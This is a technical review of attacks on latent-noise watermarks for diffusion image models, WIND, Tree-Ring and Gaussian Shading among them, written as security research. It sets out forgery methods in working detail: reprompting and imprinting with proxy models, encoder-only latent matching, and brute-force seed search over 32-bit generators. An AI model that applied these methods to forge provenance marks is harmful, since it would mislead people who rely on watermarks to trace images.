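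Later work narrowed the gap. According to *Distilling Diffusion Models into Conditional GANs* (2024), simple training on pairs gives worse pictures than newer distillation methods, but the choice of $d$ matters a lot. With a measure closer to human perception, training on pairs could beat one of those newer methods on CIFAR-10 with less computing, even counting the computing used to make the pairs. Berman and colleagues improved FID by up to 40% over earlier offline methods. They also found that similar pictures tend to come from nearby noise arrays, which may help a student handle noise it has never seen. *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (2023) used fewer pairs on CIFAR-10, between 100,000 and 500,000, but they were only one of several training signals, so the number doesn't show how many pairs would be enough on their own.

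Most of these experiments used pairs made by running the model forwards, but pairs made by inversion are also useful. *Simple ReFlow* (2024) inverted real training pictures, including 50,000 from CIFAR-10, and mixed the results with ordinary generated pairs. This improved the new generator as long as no more than about half of the pairs were inverted. Above that, the generator began to overfit, meaning it learned those particular pairs too closely. *Balanced conic rectified flow* (2025) similarly uses real pictures and their inverted noise to train a flow model. An attacker with an inversion service would get the same kind of data, but tens of thousands of pairs would probably be too few without another source of data.

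The inverters needed far fewer pairs because they started from the original model's weights. Yang, Fang and colleagues needed only about 20 minutes of training on one GPU. Chen and colleagues also tried training their main network from random weights with everything else unchanged, and it failed to learn. One failed run doesn't show that the task is impossible, and neither group tried starting from a similar public model, the obvious option for an outsider. Still, these small numbers don't mean that a few thousand pairs would let anyone invert a private model.

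### What the hardness theorem proves

Arabi and colleagues also cite a theoretical result from *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (Duman Keles and Hegde, 2023) when they explain that a forger lacks the private weights. Hegde co-wrote the WIND paper too.

The result concerns ReLU networks, which repeatedly multiply their inputs by weights, add constants and replace negative results with 0. The solver receives such a network $G$ and a target $x$, and has to answer one of two questions:

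- Exact inversion: is there an input $z$ with $G(z)=x$?
- Approximate inversion: is there an input $z$ with $\|G(z)-x\|_p<\delta$?

Here $\delta$ is the allowed error and $p$ selects the way of measuring distance, with $p=2$ for ordinary straight-line distance.

The proof for exact inversion turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, called $k$-SAT, there are $n$ unknowns that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Each clause has $k$ parts, at least one of which must hold. Duman Keles and Hegde write true as 1 and false as −1, and build one unit for each clause. For the example it is

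$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-z_a+z_b-z_c-2)$$

Each unit equals 1 if all three parts of its clause fail and 0 otherwise. The next layer adds these values, so the network outputs 0 only when every clause holds. Finding an input that produces 0 therefore solves the puzzle. Extra layers extend the argument from inputs of 1 and −1 to all real numbers.

Nobody has proved that such puzzles are hard, so the theorems depend on unproved assumptions. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) holds that, with long enough clauses, no method is substantially faster than trying all $2^n$ combinations. Formally, for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a clause length $k$ for which no algorithm solves every puzzle in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps. If SETH is true, exact inversion of four-layer networks is equally hard in the worst case. Duman Keles and Hegde prove the same bound for approximate inversion of five-layer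 networks when $p$ is odd. For even $p$, including ordinary distance, they prove a weaker but still exponential bound, assuming only that puzzles with three-part clauses take exponential time.

These limits on inversion are real, but they don't show that keeping the weights secret protects anything, because **the solver already has the weights**. In the example, the weights contain the entire puzzle, and solving it is still hard. Anything this theorem made hard for an attacker would be just as hard for the owner, whose watermark detector also has to invert pictures.

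The theorem is also about the worst case. It shows that some specially constructed networks are hard to invert, but doesn't establish whether trained diffusion models are. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) proves that inverting ReLU networks is hard in the worst case, even with two layers and known weights, but that a fast method succeeds with high probability under moderate conditions. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) gives another provable method for known networks that meet certain conditions, for example on how the layers grow in size.

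Even the approximate version of the problem differs from watermark detection, because any input whose picture is close to the target solves it, while a detector needs an estimate close to the original noise. Zeng and colleagues' face experiment showed that matching the picture doesn't require recovering the noise, since AIDI rebuilt the pictures almost perfectly from largely wrong noise. Duman Keles and Hegde mention text-to-image diffusion models as an example, but the unknown input there is the encoded prompt, not the initial noise.

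A theorem that supported WIND's argument would have to show that any outsider who has pictures but no weights, and can recover enough noise to fool the detector, can also build a good copy of the model. Such a theorem would probably fail for a private model that closely resembles a public one, because the public model might already invert the private model's pictures well enough.

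## Can an outsider recover the noise with a different model?

An outsider can recover the noise at least roughly. In several experiments, attackers with one marked picture and a public model forged Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading marks, even when the owner's private model differed considerably from the public one. The recovered noise usually matches the original poorly, so success depends heavily on how much error the owner's detector allows.

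### WIND's own forgery test

Arabi and colleagues tested a forgery against WIND with two versions of Stable Diffusion 2, one private and one public. The attacker inverted a marked picture with the public model, then used it to generate a new picture from the recovered noise. The owner then inverted the forgery with the private model and compared the result with the original noise.

The forgeries had an average cosine similarity of 0.166 (standard deviation 0.063), compared with 0.888 for genuine pictures. Their average was 5.3 standard deviations below the threshold of 0.5. Arabi and colleagues conclude that this attack fails, even though they let the attacker reuse the original prompt, which they treat as the attacker's best case.

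The figure of 0.166 understates how well the public model recovers noise, because it includes errors from two changes of model. The attacker uses the public model to invert the private model's picture, and the owner then uses the private model to invert the public model's picture. Arabi and colleagues do not report the similarity after the attacker's inversion alone. If both changes did equal damage and their errors were independent, the two similarities would multiply to give 0.166, so each would be about 0.41.

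Whether 0.166 is a strong trace depends on how much the similarity of unrelated arrays varies by chance. In theory, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{16384}$, or about 0.008. Arabi and colleagues report that value in one table but 0.053 in another. The 0.053 may be a copying mistake, since it is identical to the figure for genuine pictures in the same table. The average forgery is about 21 standard deviations above 0 if the correct value is 0.008, but only about three if it is 0.053.

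The paper's own results fit a standard deviation of 0.008 better than one of 0.053. After 50 rounds of regeneration (adding noise and rebuilding the picture), its search still found the right array among 10,000, at an average similarity of 0.121. If the standard deviation were 0.008, the closest of 10,000 unrelated arrays would typically have a similarity of about 0.03. If it were 0.053, that similarity would be about 0.20, and wrong arrays would regularly have scored higher than the right one.

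A similarity of 0.166 is a very clear trace, because even the closest of 100,000 unrelated arrays would typically reach only 0.034. If the forgeries' similarities follow a bell curve, about 98% of them would exceed 0.034, and a detector that picked the closest array would nearly always pick the one the attacker had copied.

The more robust version of WIND works this way. It searches all the arrays and takes the closest one as the match, with no threshold. As described, it would also find a match for every ordinary photograph, so a working detector needs a threshold. The table shows the owner's options.

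| Picture the owner inverts | Average similarity to the original noise |
|---|---|
| Genuine, unaltered | 0.888 |
| Genuine, regenerated once | 0.824 |
| Genuine, regenerated 10 times | 0.493 |
| Genuine, regenerated 20 times | 0.342 |
| Genuine, regenerated 40 times | 0.170 |
| Forged with the public model | 0.166 |
| Genuine, regenerated 50 times | 0.121 |
| Unrelated | 0.000 |

A genuine picture that someone has regenerated 40 times has about the same similarity as a forgery, so no threshold can accept the genuine picture and reject the forgery. Arabi and colleagues measured resistance to forgery at a threshold of 0.5, but they measured robustness to editing with a search that uses no threshold. Their results therefore don't show that a single detector achieves both.

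A threshold of 0.35 may still be a workable compromise. It would reject more than 99% of these forgeries, again assuming a bell curve, and would accept a typical picture after ten rounds of regeneration. An owner might not mind failing to recognize pictures that someone has regenerated 40 times. But Arabi and colleagues give no similarities for cropped or rotated pictures, which people produce far more often. They also tested only one public model with one inversion method.

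The same trace would probably be enough to forge Gaussian Shading. If two arrays follow bell curves and have cosine similarity $c$, the share of entries with the same sign is

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin c}{\pi}$$

At $c=0.166$ this is 55%, barely better than guessing. But if the errors were independent, a majority vote among 64 copies would still recover about 80% of the message. In the tests by Müller and colleagues, the detector accepted a picture if at least about 71% of the message bits were right.

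### Forging with an unrelated model

Müller and colleagues developed two methods for attacking Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, using Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy model. The attacker needed only one watermarked image per forgery and did not know the private weights or the watermark's keys.

**Reprompting** is essentially the attack tested in the WIND paper, but with a new, harmful prompt. In an improved version, the attacker tries three prompts. For Gaussian Shading, the attacker also redraws the noise three times while keeping the sign of each value.

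**Imprinting** puts the mark on an existing picture, such as a real news photograph. The attacker searches for a change $\delta$ to the photograph's latent that makes the proxy model invert it to nearly the same noise as the marked picture:

$$\min_\delta\ \big\|I_A(\mathcal E_A(x_c)+\delta)-I_A(\mathcal E_A(x_w))\big\|_2$$

Here $x_c$ is the photograph, $x_w$ is the marked picture, and $\mathcal E_A$ and $I_A$ are the proxy model's encoder and inversion. The formula does not include the private model, so the attacker relies on the match still holding when the owner inverts the altered photograph with different weights.

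Four models stood in for the private model: SDXL, PixArt-Σ, FLUX.1 and a version of the proxy that Müller and colleagues had fine-tuned on anime pictures. PixArt-Σ and FLUX.1 use transformers, a different network design from the proxy's, and their developers trained them from scratch. For Gaussian Shading, the detector had a false-alarm rate of one in a million and chose among 100,000 possible users. For Tree-Ring, the false-alarm rate was 1%.

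The table gives the percentage of forgeries that the owner's detector accepted. The figures for basic reprompting come from 1,000 marked pictures per model and scheme, and the others from 100.

| Private model | Gaussian Shading: reprompting | Improved reprompting | Imprinting | Tree-Ring: reprompting | Improved reprompting | Imprinting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anime version of the proxy | 98.3 | 100 | 100 | 89.6 | 100 | 100 |
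| SDXL | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | 99 |
| PixArt-Σ | 93.4 | 100 | 96 | 87.5 | 99 | 84 |
| FLUX.1 | 65.6 | 88 | 95 | 12.8 | 35 | 23 |

Every Gaussian Shading forgery that passed was also traced to a user, and it was always the user whose picture the attacker had copied.

The figures for improved reprompting somewhat overstate its success, because they count a success if any of the three Tree-Ring attempts or nine Gaussian Shading attempts passes. An attacker without access to the detector wouldn't know which attempt had worked. But someone who only wants to discredit the watermark could publish all of them. Basic reprompting also already succeeds most of the time on every model except FLUX.1.

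These results are compatible with WIND's test, although they look very different. The reprompted forgeries against SDXL had 91% of their message bits right on average. If the errors are independent, that requires a similarity of only about 0.26, or somewhat more if they cluster. Such a forgery would also fail at WIND's threshold of 0.5, though Müller and colleagues did not test WIND. The proxy models in both studies gave a rough estimate of the noise, but WIND's detector required a closer one.

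Imprinting visibly damages the image. After the full 150-step search, the typical pixel error was about a tenth of the range from black to white, and small faces and lettering were damaged most. Müller and colleagues show that the attacker can restrict the changes to other parts of the image. A shorter search also does less damage and can still fool the detector, which accepted 99% of the Gaussian Shading forgeries against SDXL after 20 steps.

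### Why Tree-Ring held up better on FLUX.1

FLUX.1 is the model least like the proxy, but that can't fully explain Tree-Ring's low forgery rate there, because Gaussian Shading was much easier to forge on the same model. The two marks fill very different shares of the noise. FLUX.1's noise has 16 layers, or channels, while the other three models' noise has four. Müller and colleagues used Tree-Ring's standard settings, which put the rings in one channel, so on FLUX.1 the rings occupy part of one sixteenth of the noise. Gaussian Shading fills all 16 channels and repeats each message bit 256 times.

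Even so, 12.8% is well above the 1% expected by chance. For the best of three attempts, chance would give about 3%, while Müller and colleagues observed 35%.

The faint mark gave the owner little advantage either. After one strong regeneration with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the detector still found Tree-Ring in every SDXL picture but in only 13% of the FLUX.1 pictures. An attacker with many pictures that carry the same rings doesn't need a proxy model. Averaging 5,000 of them gave a pattern, and when it was added to ordinary photographs, 90% of them passed as Tree-Ring on FLUX.1. That attack failed completely against Gaussian Shading, as long as the owner used a new key for every picture.

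### Does the proxy have to be related to the private model?

Müller and colleagues also ran basic reprompting on every pairing of seven models, using each as both the attacker's model and the owner's. Forgeries transferred between Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Waifu Diffusion, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.4, with nearly all message bits intact. This is not very surprising, since these models are closely related.

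Common Canvas and Mitsua Diffusion One have the same network design as Stable Diffusion, but their developers trained them from scratch on different pictures. Forgeries still carried over well in both directions.

Common Canvas is less independent than it first appears. Müller and colleagues compared the weights and found that its autoencoder matched Stable Diffusion 2.1's to within 0.001 throughout. Mitsua's autoencoder gives clearly different latents, which is consistent with its developers' statement that they trained it from scratch. Mitsua is therefore better evidence that an attacker's model can work without sharing any trained part with the owner's.

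These findings are a problem for an owner who fine-tunes a public model and treats the result as private. Müller and colleagues made the anime model by training Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 captioned pictures, and they tested the forgery at intervals during training. Longer training weakened the attack at first, but the effect levelled off after about 4,000 steps, and the average forgery still passed the detectors for both watermarks.

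All these "private" models were public models from 2022 to 2024 that the experimenters treated as private, so they could check every forgery with the true weights. The tests therefore did not cover a service whose design is secret, or a recent private model such as Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6. The FLUX.1 results suggest that the outcome on such systems could vary a good deal with the watermark and how much of the noise it fills.

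### Stricter thresholds and other settings

Müller and colleagues found no match threshold that rejected the forgeries but still accepted genuine pictures after common edits, so demanding a closer match would not be a reliable defence. They tested the anime model and PixArt-Σ, with edits including JPEG compression, added noise, a small rotation and a slight crop. Scattering black and white dots over a genuine picture, for instance, reduced its match to about the level of the forgeries. Some forgeries even matched as well as unedited genuine pictures.

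A stricter threshold might do more for FLUX.1, which that comparison did not include. On FLUX.1, reprompted Gaussian Shading forgeries matched an average of 74% of the message bits, compared with 100% for unedited genuine pictures. Requiring 87.5% would exclude most of these forgeries, but the detector would also miss genuine pictures that had been regenerated, which averaged only 72%. Imprinted forgeries reached 81% by the end of the search, and the experiment does not show that this was their limit.

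Changing the sampler doesn't prevent forgery either. Müller and colleagues tested SDXL with the owner using DPM, a faster sampler, instead of DDIM. Forgery became harder, but the owner also became much worse at detecting genuine watermarks and would have to loosen the detection threshold to compensate. The attacker did about equally well using either sampler and didn't need to know which one the owner had used.

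### Forging with only an autoencoder

An attacker may not need a proxy for the denoising network. In *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image*, Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) forged marks with one marked picture and an autoencoder. They start from the fact that owners invert pictures with an empty prompt, whatever the original prompt was. Many different pictures can therefore lead back to the same mark, and the latents of those pictures should form a region that an attacker can target.

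To check this, they generated 1,000 pictures with one Tree-Ring-style mark and 1,000 without it. A linear classifier separated the two sets of latents perfectly. Moving an unmarked latent in the direction the classifier found made the owner's detector accept it. This was only a demonstration, since an attacker would need many pictures with the same mark and would have little control over the result.

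The actual attack aims at the latent of a single marked picture:

$$\min_\delta\ \big\|\mathcal E(x_c+\delta)-\mathcal E(x_w)\big\|_2+\lambda\|\delta\|_2$$

This time $\delta$ is a change to the pixels of the cover picture $x_c$. The left-hand term pulls the latent of the altered picture towards that of the marked picture $x_w$, and the right-hand term keeps the change small, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The attack works because a slight but well-chosen change in the pixels can move an encoder's latent a long way. A person sees the cover picture with some faint texture, but the encoder maps it close to the latent of the marked picture. When the owner inverts that latent, they recover noise close to the marked picture's.

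The outsider never learns the noise in this attack. Arabi and colleagues had conceded that someone might forge WIND's noise without inverting the model, and this attack is one way to try. Niv Cohen co-wrote both papers.

Jain and colleagues tested the attack on 200 pairs of pictures for each setting. The table also includes RingID, a successor to Tree-Ring that can distinguish more keys. The ranges show how success varied with the amount of visible change the attacker allowed.

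| Watermark | Forgeries accepted, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Forgeries accepted, Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Test for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 79–91% | 80–94% | p-value below 0.05 |
| RingID | 100% | 100% | p-value below 0.05 |
| WIND | 97.56% | 100% | p-value below 0.05 |
| Gaussian Shading | 97% | 100% | False-alarm rate of one in a million |

The changes were smaller than with imprinting. For WIND on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the typical pixel error was between 2% and 4% of the full range. Jain and colleagues made forgery easier by copying marks from pictures with simple prompts, which have less fine detail to hide the mark. This is fair, because a real attacker could also choose such pictures. The researchers counted only the first attempt at each forgery.

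### How much the WIND result proves

The test behind the success rates of 97.56% and 100% against WIND was lenient. It required only a p-value below 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce such a good match in fewer than one in 20 unmarked pictures. A service that used this test on a million unmarked pictures could expect about 50,000 false alarms. A real detector would have to be much stricter, and some of the forgeries might then fail.

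Jain and colleagues also do not say whether "the extracted key", which they compare with the key in the marked picture, is WIND's full noise array or only the group pattern. The group pattern, which WIND borrows from RingID, is much easier to forge.

The Gaussian Shading result is more convincing because that mark fills the whole array and the test was far stricter. If the attack moves a latent close enough to pass Gaussian Shading's test, the owner's inversion should also return something that resembles WIND's full array. But by the earlier estimate, a similarity of about 0.11 is enough to get 71% of Gaussian Shading's message bits right, so passing that test doesn't imply that the forgeries would reach a similarity of 0.5. Settling the question would require measuring the similarity between the full arrays, as Arabi and colleagues did for their own attack.

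Another problem with the claim that the attacker can use a different autoencoder from the owner's is that Jain and colleagues tested it only on Stable Diffusion 2.0. They used the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in every experiment, so in the tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which produced the figure of 97.56%, the attacker had the owner's autoencoder.

Even that proxy was probably very similar to the owner's autoencoder. Müller and colleagues ran 100 photographs through several autoencoders and found that those of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Waifu Diffusion gave very similar latents. They did not test versions 1.4 and 2.0, but these belong to the same family. This similarity is consistent with the proxy's results, which were no worse than those of the owner's own autoencoder and slightly better for WIND. The experiment is evidence that forgery works with a nearly identical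 autoencoder, but it provides little evidence about whether forgery works when the owner has trained a new one and kept it secret.

Many owners may not have trained their own autoencoder, since that is a separate job from training the diffusion model and developers often reuse an existing one. Common Canvas uses the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and PixArt-Σ's autoencoder produces latents much like SDXL's. If a private model uses a public autoencoder, the attack needs no access to anything secret.

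Both groups also adapted their methods to remove watermarks. Both attacks worked well on Tree-Ring. On Gaussian Shading, the attack that used a full proxy model did better than the one that used only an autoencoder. The autoencoder attack never removed WIND.

### Finding the seed by search

An outsider can sometimes get the exact noise by guessing the seed instead of inverting the picture. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) develops a seed search for stealing prompts and finds that a rough estimate of the noise is useless for that purpose. To work out the style words in a prompt, a thief compares candidate pictures with the original, and differences in the noise easily outweigh the effect of a few words. The noise had to be correct to within a mean squared error of about 0.1 (a similarity of about 0.95), which is far more accurate than a watermark forger needs.

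The search rests on a simple observation, which is that a finished picture's latent still slightly resembles the noise it came from. For each possible seed $s$, the attacker generates the noise $\epsilon_s$ and computes its distance from the picture's latent:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathcal E(x)_i-\epsilon_{s,i}\big)^2$$

The attacker picks the seed with the smallest distance. This requires the encoder and the rule that turns seeds into noise, but each guess takes little compute because the attacker never runs the denoising network.

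The latent only faintly resembles the true noise. Across 1,000 pictures, the average distance between them was 1.98, compared with 2.00 for noise from a random seed. The search still works because the latent is the same in every comparison and the array is long, so even a slight, consistent resemblance can single out one seed. Mächtle and colleagues also tried to find the noise by numerical optimisation, without going through seeds. This reduced the distance to 1.00, the same as an array of zeros would achieve.

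Whether an outsider can recover the noise depends on the number of possible seeds, which is often surprisingly small. The reference code for Stable Diffusion 3.5 picks a seed between 0 and 100,000. Several popular programs for running public models allow much larger seeds but create the noise with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. On a CPU, PyTorch's random number generator uses only the last 32 bits of the seed, so it can produce only about 4.3 billion different noise arrays.

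Mächtle and colleagues ran three tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5:

- They generated 1,000 pictures with the reference code and searched all 100,000 seeds for each. The search found the right seed every time, in about 85 seconds per picture.
- They collected 895 pictures from CivitAI, a website where people share generated pictures and often their settings. The search had to pick the true seed from among 100,000 random ones and succeeded for 95% of the pictures. They suspect that people had edited the others or had used a different random number generator.
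- They took 50 CivitAI pictures and searched the entire 32-bit range. The search found all 50 seeds and needed about 140 minutes per picture on two server processors.

Mächtle and colleagues chose pictures for the last test whose noise they already knew came from the 32-bit generator, so the perfect score does not apply to pictures in general. But 95% of the seeds in their CivitAI collection fell within the 32-bit range, so the weakness was common among people who ran these models themselves.

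A private service is harder to attack because the attacker has to know or guess the encoder, the shape of the noise array and the random number generator. Mächtle and colleagues assumed that all three were known, and they did not test a proxy encoder or try to forge a watermark.

Still, an implementation flaw could expose a sound design to this search. WIND's seeds are hashes, typically 256 bits long, so there are too many to search. But if a developer passed the hash to a generator that keeps only 32 bits, there would be only 4.3 billion possible noise arrays, and an outsider with a suitable encoder might find the right one in a few hours. Gaussian Shading is less exposed because the signs of its noise come directly from a cipher with a 256-bit key.

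Recovering the exact noise would not guarantee a successful forgery either. The attacker would still have to generate the new picture with a public model, and the owner would invert it with the private one. Exact noise would therefore remove only one of the two changes of model in WIND's forgery test. If each change reduces the similarity by the same factor, the average would rise from 0.166 to about 0.41. That is below the threshold of 0.5 but above the 0.342 of genuine pictures after 20 rounds of regeneration.

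Longer seeds would stop the search and barely slow down picture generation. Mächtle and colleagues propose a cryptographic generator with 256-bit seeds. It takes about eight times as long to make the noise, but that step takes less than 0.04% of the time needed to generate a picture. The change would protect only new pictures, since anyone can still search for the seeds of those already published.

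## Why can one model invert another model's images?

A public model can roughly invert a private model's pictures mainly because training pushes both models towards the same way of matching noise to pictures. The two models also often compress pictures in similar ways, and in many models the finished latent (the compressed picture) still resembles the noise it came from. But some researchers use inversion to tell models apart, so not all models can match noise to pictures in nearly the same way.

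### Training data determine the ideal map

No network can perfectly predict the noise $\epsilon$ in a training mixture $z_t$, because many combinations of latent and noise give the same mixture. The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the average over all those combinations:

$$\epsilon^*(z_t,t)=\mathbb E[\epsilon\mid z_t]$$

This average depends on the noise schedule and on how common each latent is in the training data, not on the network's design or weights. Since DDIM adds only a fixed formula, two perfectly trained networks would make the same picture from the same noise and recover the same noise from the same picture, even if their weights were completely different.

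*Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) makes this argument for infinitely small steps. In the usual case, the array then follows the equation

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=f(t)\,z-\tfrac12\,g(t)^2\,\nabla_z\log p_t(z)$$

where the schedule sets $f$ and $g$, and $p_t$ is the distribution of noisy arrays at time $t$. The gradient, called the score, points towards arrays that are more common, and equals $-\epsilon^*/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Nothing in the equation is specific to one network. The paper therefore calls the noise behind a picture "uniquely identifiable", given enough training data, a large enough network and accurate enough training.

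Real models never quite meet those conditions, and a private model and its proxy usually also have different training data. Whether the proxy works in practice therefore depends on how much error a moderate difference between the models adds to the inversion.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose a picture consists of two independent numbers that follow bell curves centred on 0. In the private model's data, their standard deviations (spreads) are 2 and 0.5. At step $t$, a number with spread $\sigma$ has variance

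$$v_t=\bar\alpha_t\sigma^2+1-\bar\alpha_t$$

and its score is $-z/v_t$. Putting this into the equation shows that $z/\sqrt{v_t}$ stays constant along the path. The variance is 1 at the noise end and $\sigma^2$ at the picture end, so the model simply multiplies each noise value by its spread. The noise $(1,-1)$ becomes the picture $(2,-0.5)$.

Now suppose an outsider's proxy learned from data with spreads of 1.5 and 0.8. It inverts the picture by dividing by those numbers:

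$$\left(\frac{2}{1.5},\ \frac{-0.5}{0.8}\right)\approx(1.33,\,-0.63)$$

Both values are wrong by about a third, but their signs are right, and the cosine similarity with the true noise is about 0.94. Gaussian Shading's detector uses only the signs, so its result would be the same as with the true noise.

The recovered signs are less reliable when the two datasets vary in different directions. Suppose the proxy has the right spreads, 2 and 0.5, but along axes tilted 20° clockwise. It then recovers about $(1.11,\,0.05)$. The second sign flips, and the similarity falls to 0.67.

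The example also shows why inversion is more sensitive to small errors than generation. If one number in the picture has a spread of only 0.01, an error of 0.01 is hardly visible but changes the recovered noise by 1, which is one standard deviation. Two models that make nearly identical pictures from the same noise can therefore recover rather different noise from the same picture.

Real pictures don't follow bell curves, but this simple model still explains a lot. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) studied models trained on separate parts of one dataset. They found that the averages and spreads the parts have in common predict much of what the models generate. Their theory also predicts that limited data cause errors in directions where the pictures vary little, because models trained on too few pictures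 shrink the spread in those directions too much. In the example, a proxy that had shrunk the spread of 0.5 to 0.25 would recover −2 instead of −1.

Two large collections of ordinary pictures probably share many of these statistics even if no picture appears in both. That would help explain how forgeries could carry over between models trained from scratch on different pictures.

### How closely trained models agree

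The broadest test is in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023), where Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave pairs of models the same 10,000 noise arrays and used samplers that add no randomness. A neural network built to detect copied images then scored how similar the two models' pictures were. Their reproducibility score is the share of image pairs that scored above 0.6, and pairs above 0.4 already look very alike.

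Among seven models trained on CIFAR-10, even the two least similar scored 0.7. The seven included convolutional networks and a transformer, and differed in their training methods, noise schedules and samplers. Two older kinds of image generator, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, showed no such agreement.

All seven models were trained on the same pictures, which makes agreement easier than it would be for an outsider's model. In another experiment, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained a second model on pictures generated by a first one. The second model never saw the noise behind those pictures, but the two still scored 0.80. Learning the same range of pictures was enough to make the two models map noise to pictures in similar ways, as the theory predicts.

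Models that generate a chosen class of object also agreed, as long as they received the same class and the same noise. In inpainting, where a model fills in a missing part of a picture, models of the same architecture still agreed, but convolutional networks agreed much less with transformers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that inpainting may give the network arrays unlike those it was trained on, where nothing makes different architectures behave alike.

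Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained models on non-overlapping sets of face photographs. With enough photographs, the models produced nearly the same faces from the same noise. That noise included both the initial noise and the fresh noise the sampler adds at every step, so the result is not ideal evidence for transfer between a private model and a proxy.

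Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, separated the effects of the initial noise and the added noise by rerunning the models trained on 100,000 faces each, with 250 steps and 100 trials. When the added noise was the same, the faces had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the same initial noise and 0.89 with different initial noise. When the added noise differed, the similarity was 0.02.

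So the initial noise hardly mattered in that experiment. The experiment is good evidence that separately trained networks learn nearly the same denoising, but not that they match initial noise to pictures in the same way. The tests by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues are more relevant to initial-noise watermarks because their samplers, like DDIM, let the initial noise determine the whole picture.

### Similar autoencoders

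When a network learns from latents, its training data depend on the autoencoder as well as the pictures. Two developers could train on the same photographs and still give their networks different data if their encoders turned those photographs into different latents. Sharing an autoencoder removes this difference.

Models often share an autoencoder, even when their weights are private. *NoisePrints* (Goren, Katzir and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's DALL·E 3, whose weights were never public, used the same autoencoder as Stable Diffusion. The more recent models Wan and Qwen-Image also share one.

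In the *Supplementary Material for Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller and colleagues compare how similar seven models' autoencoders are with how well forgeries transfer between them. Forgeries generally transferred better when the two models' encoders produced similar latents. Mitsua Diffusion One, which has an unusual autoencoder, is an exception, so encoder similarity can't be the whole explanation.

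The way these forgeries work may explain the exception. Suppose the proxy's encoder stores the same information as the owner's but with every sign reversed. In the two-number example, the picture $(2,-0.5)$ becomes $(-2,\,0.5)$ in the proxy's latent, and a proxy with the right spreads recovers the noise $(-1,1)$, the opposite of the true noise. But when the attacker generates a new picture from that noise, the proxy's decoder flips the signs back. The owner then encodes and inverts the new picture and recovers the true noise, $(1,-1)$.

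Differences between models that only relabel the latent cancel out when the attacker uses the same proxy to invert one picture and generate the next. The forgery can therefore succeed even if the attacker's estimate of the noise doesn't resemble the original. This fits the Mitsua result, but nobody has shown that Mitsua's autoencoder differs from the others in this way.

### The picture already resembles its noise

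The seed search worked because a finished latent slightly resembles its initial noise, and in some models the resemblance is much stronger. In the two-number example, the picture $(2,-0.5)$ has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the noise $(1,-1)$. Goren and colleagues measured this similarity in real models by encoding each generated picture and comparing its latent with the noise it came from. They used the similarity as the basis for a way to prove who made a picture.

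| Model | Numbers in the latent | Average similarity of latent and noise | Standard deviation for unrelated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 16,384 | 0.482 | 0.008 |
| SDXL | 65,536 | 0.431 | 0.004 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 262,144 | 0.202 | 0.002 |
| Wan2.1 (video) | 1,297,920 | 0.068 | 0.001 |

Goren and colleagues explain the resemblance through optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another while moving everything as short a distance as possible. For a noise array $z$ and a latent $x$,

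$$\|x-z\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|z\|^2-2\langle x,z\rangle$$

The lengths of $x$ and $z$ vary little in practice, so a short distance between the noise and the image means a large inner product $\langle x,z\rangle$, and hence a high cosine similarity. Diffusion models nearly minimize this distance for many distributions, though mathematicians have shown that they don't always reach the minimum.

The resemblance is strongest in detailed foregrounds and weak in plain areas. For one prompt asking for a minimalist logo, SDXL and a fast version of FLUX.1 produced pictures with large uniform areas, and the match fell below the researchers' very strict threshold.

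This helps a proxy considerably, because its inversion starts from the latent and only has to improve on an estimate that is already roughly right. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the latent alone would have about 66% of the noise's signs right if both followed bell curves. The figure of 0.482 also casts doubt on the earlier estimate that the attacker in WIND's test reached a similarity of only about 0.41. Inverting a picture should work at least as well as encoding it, so probably the attacker did better than that and more of the loss occurred when the owner inverted the forgery.

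The weaker resemblance in FLUX.1 is consistent with it being the hardest model to attack with Stable Diffusion 2.1, though with so few models this could be a coincidence. The distances that Mächtle and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion 3.5 imply a much weaker resemblance, with a similarity of only about 0.01, which gives an attacker almost no help in estimating the noise directly.

### Using inversion to tell models apart

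Some researchers use inversion to identify models, which seems to contradict the fact that one model can invert another's images. They want to let an owner prove that a suspect service is running a stolen copy. The owner looks for a fingerprint, an input that produces a particular picture on the owner's model but not on any other.

Teng, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, first tried existing inversion methods, which made poor fingerprints. These methods record the initial noise and the noise added at every later step. The researchers inverted a picture of a horse with four models, each trained on a different subject: bedrooms, cats, faces or churches. In most cases, the noise recovered with one model let the others rebuild the horse too.

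The four datasets have little in common, so similar training data can't explain this. A more likely reason is that the noise from all the steps together contains nearly the whole picture. Emmerling and colleagues also found that the added noise largely determines the result. The experiment shows that recovered noise can be interchangeable between models, but it provides little evidence about a watermark that is only in the initial noise.

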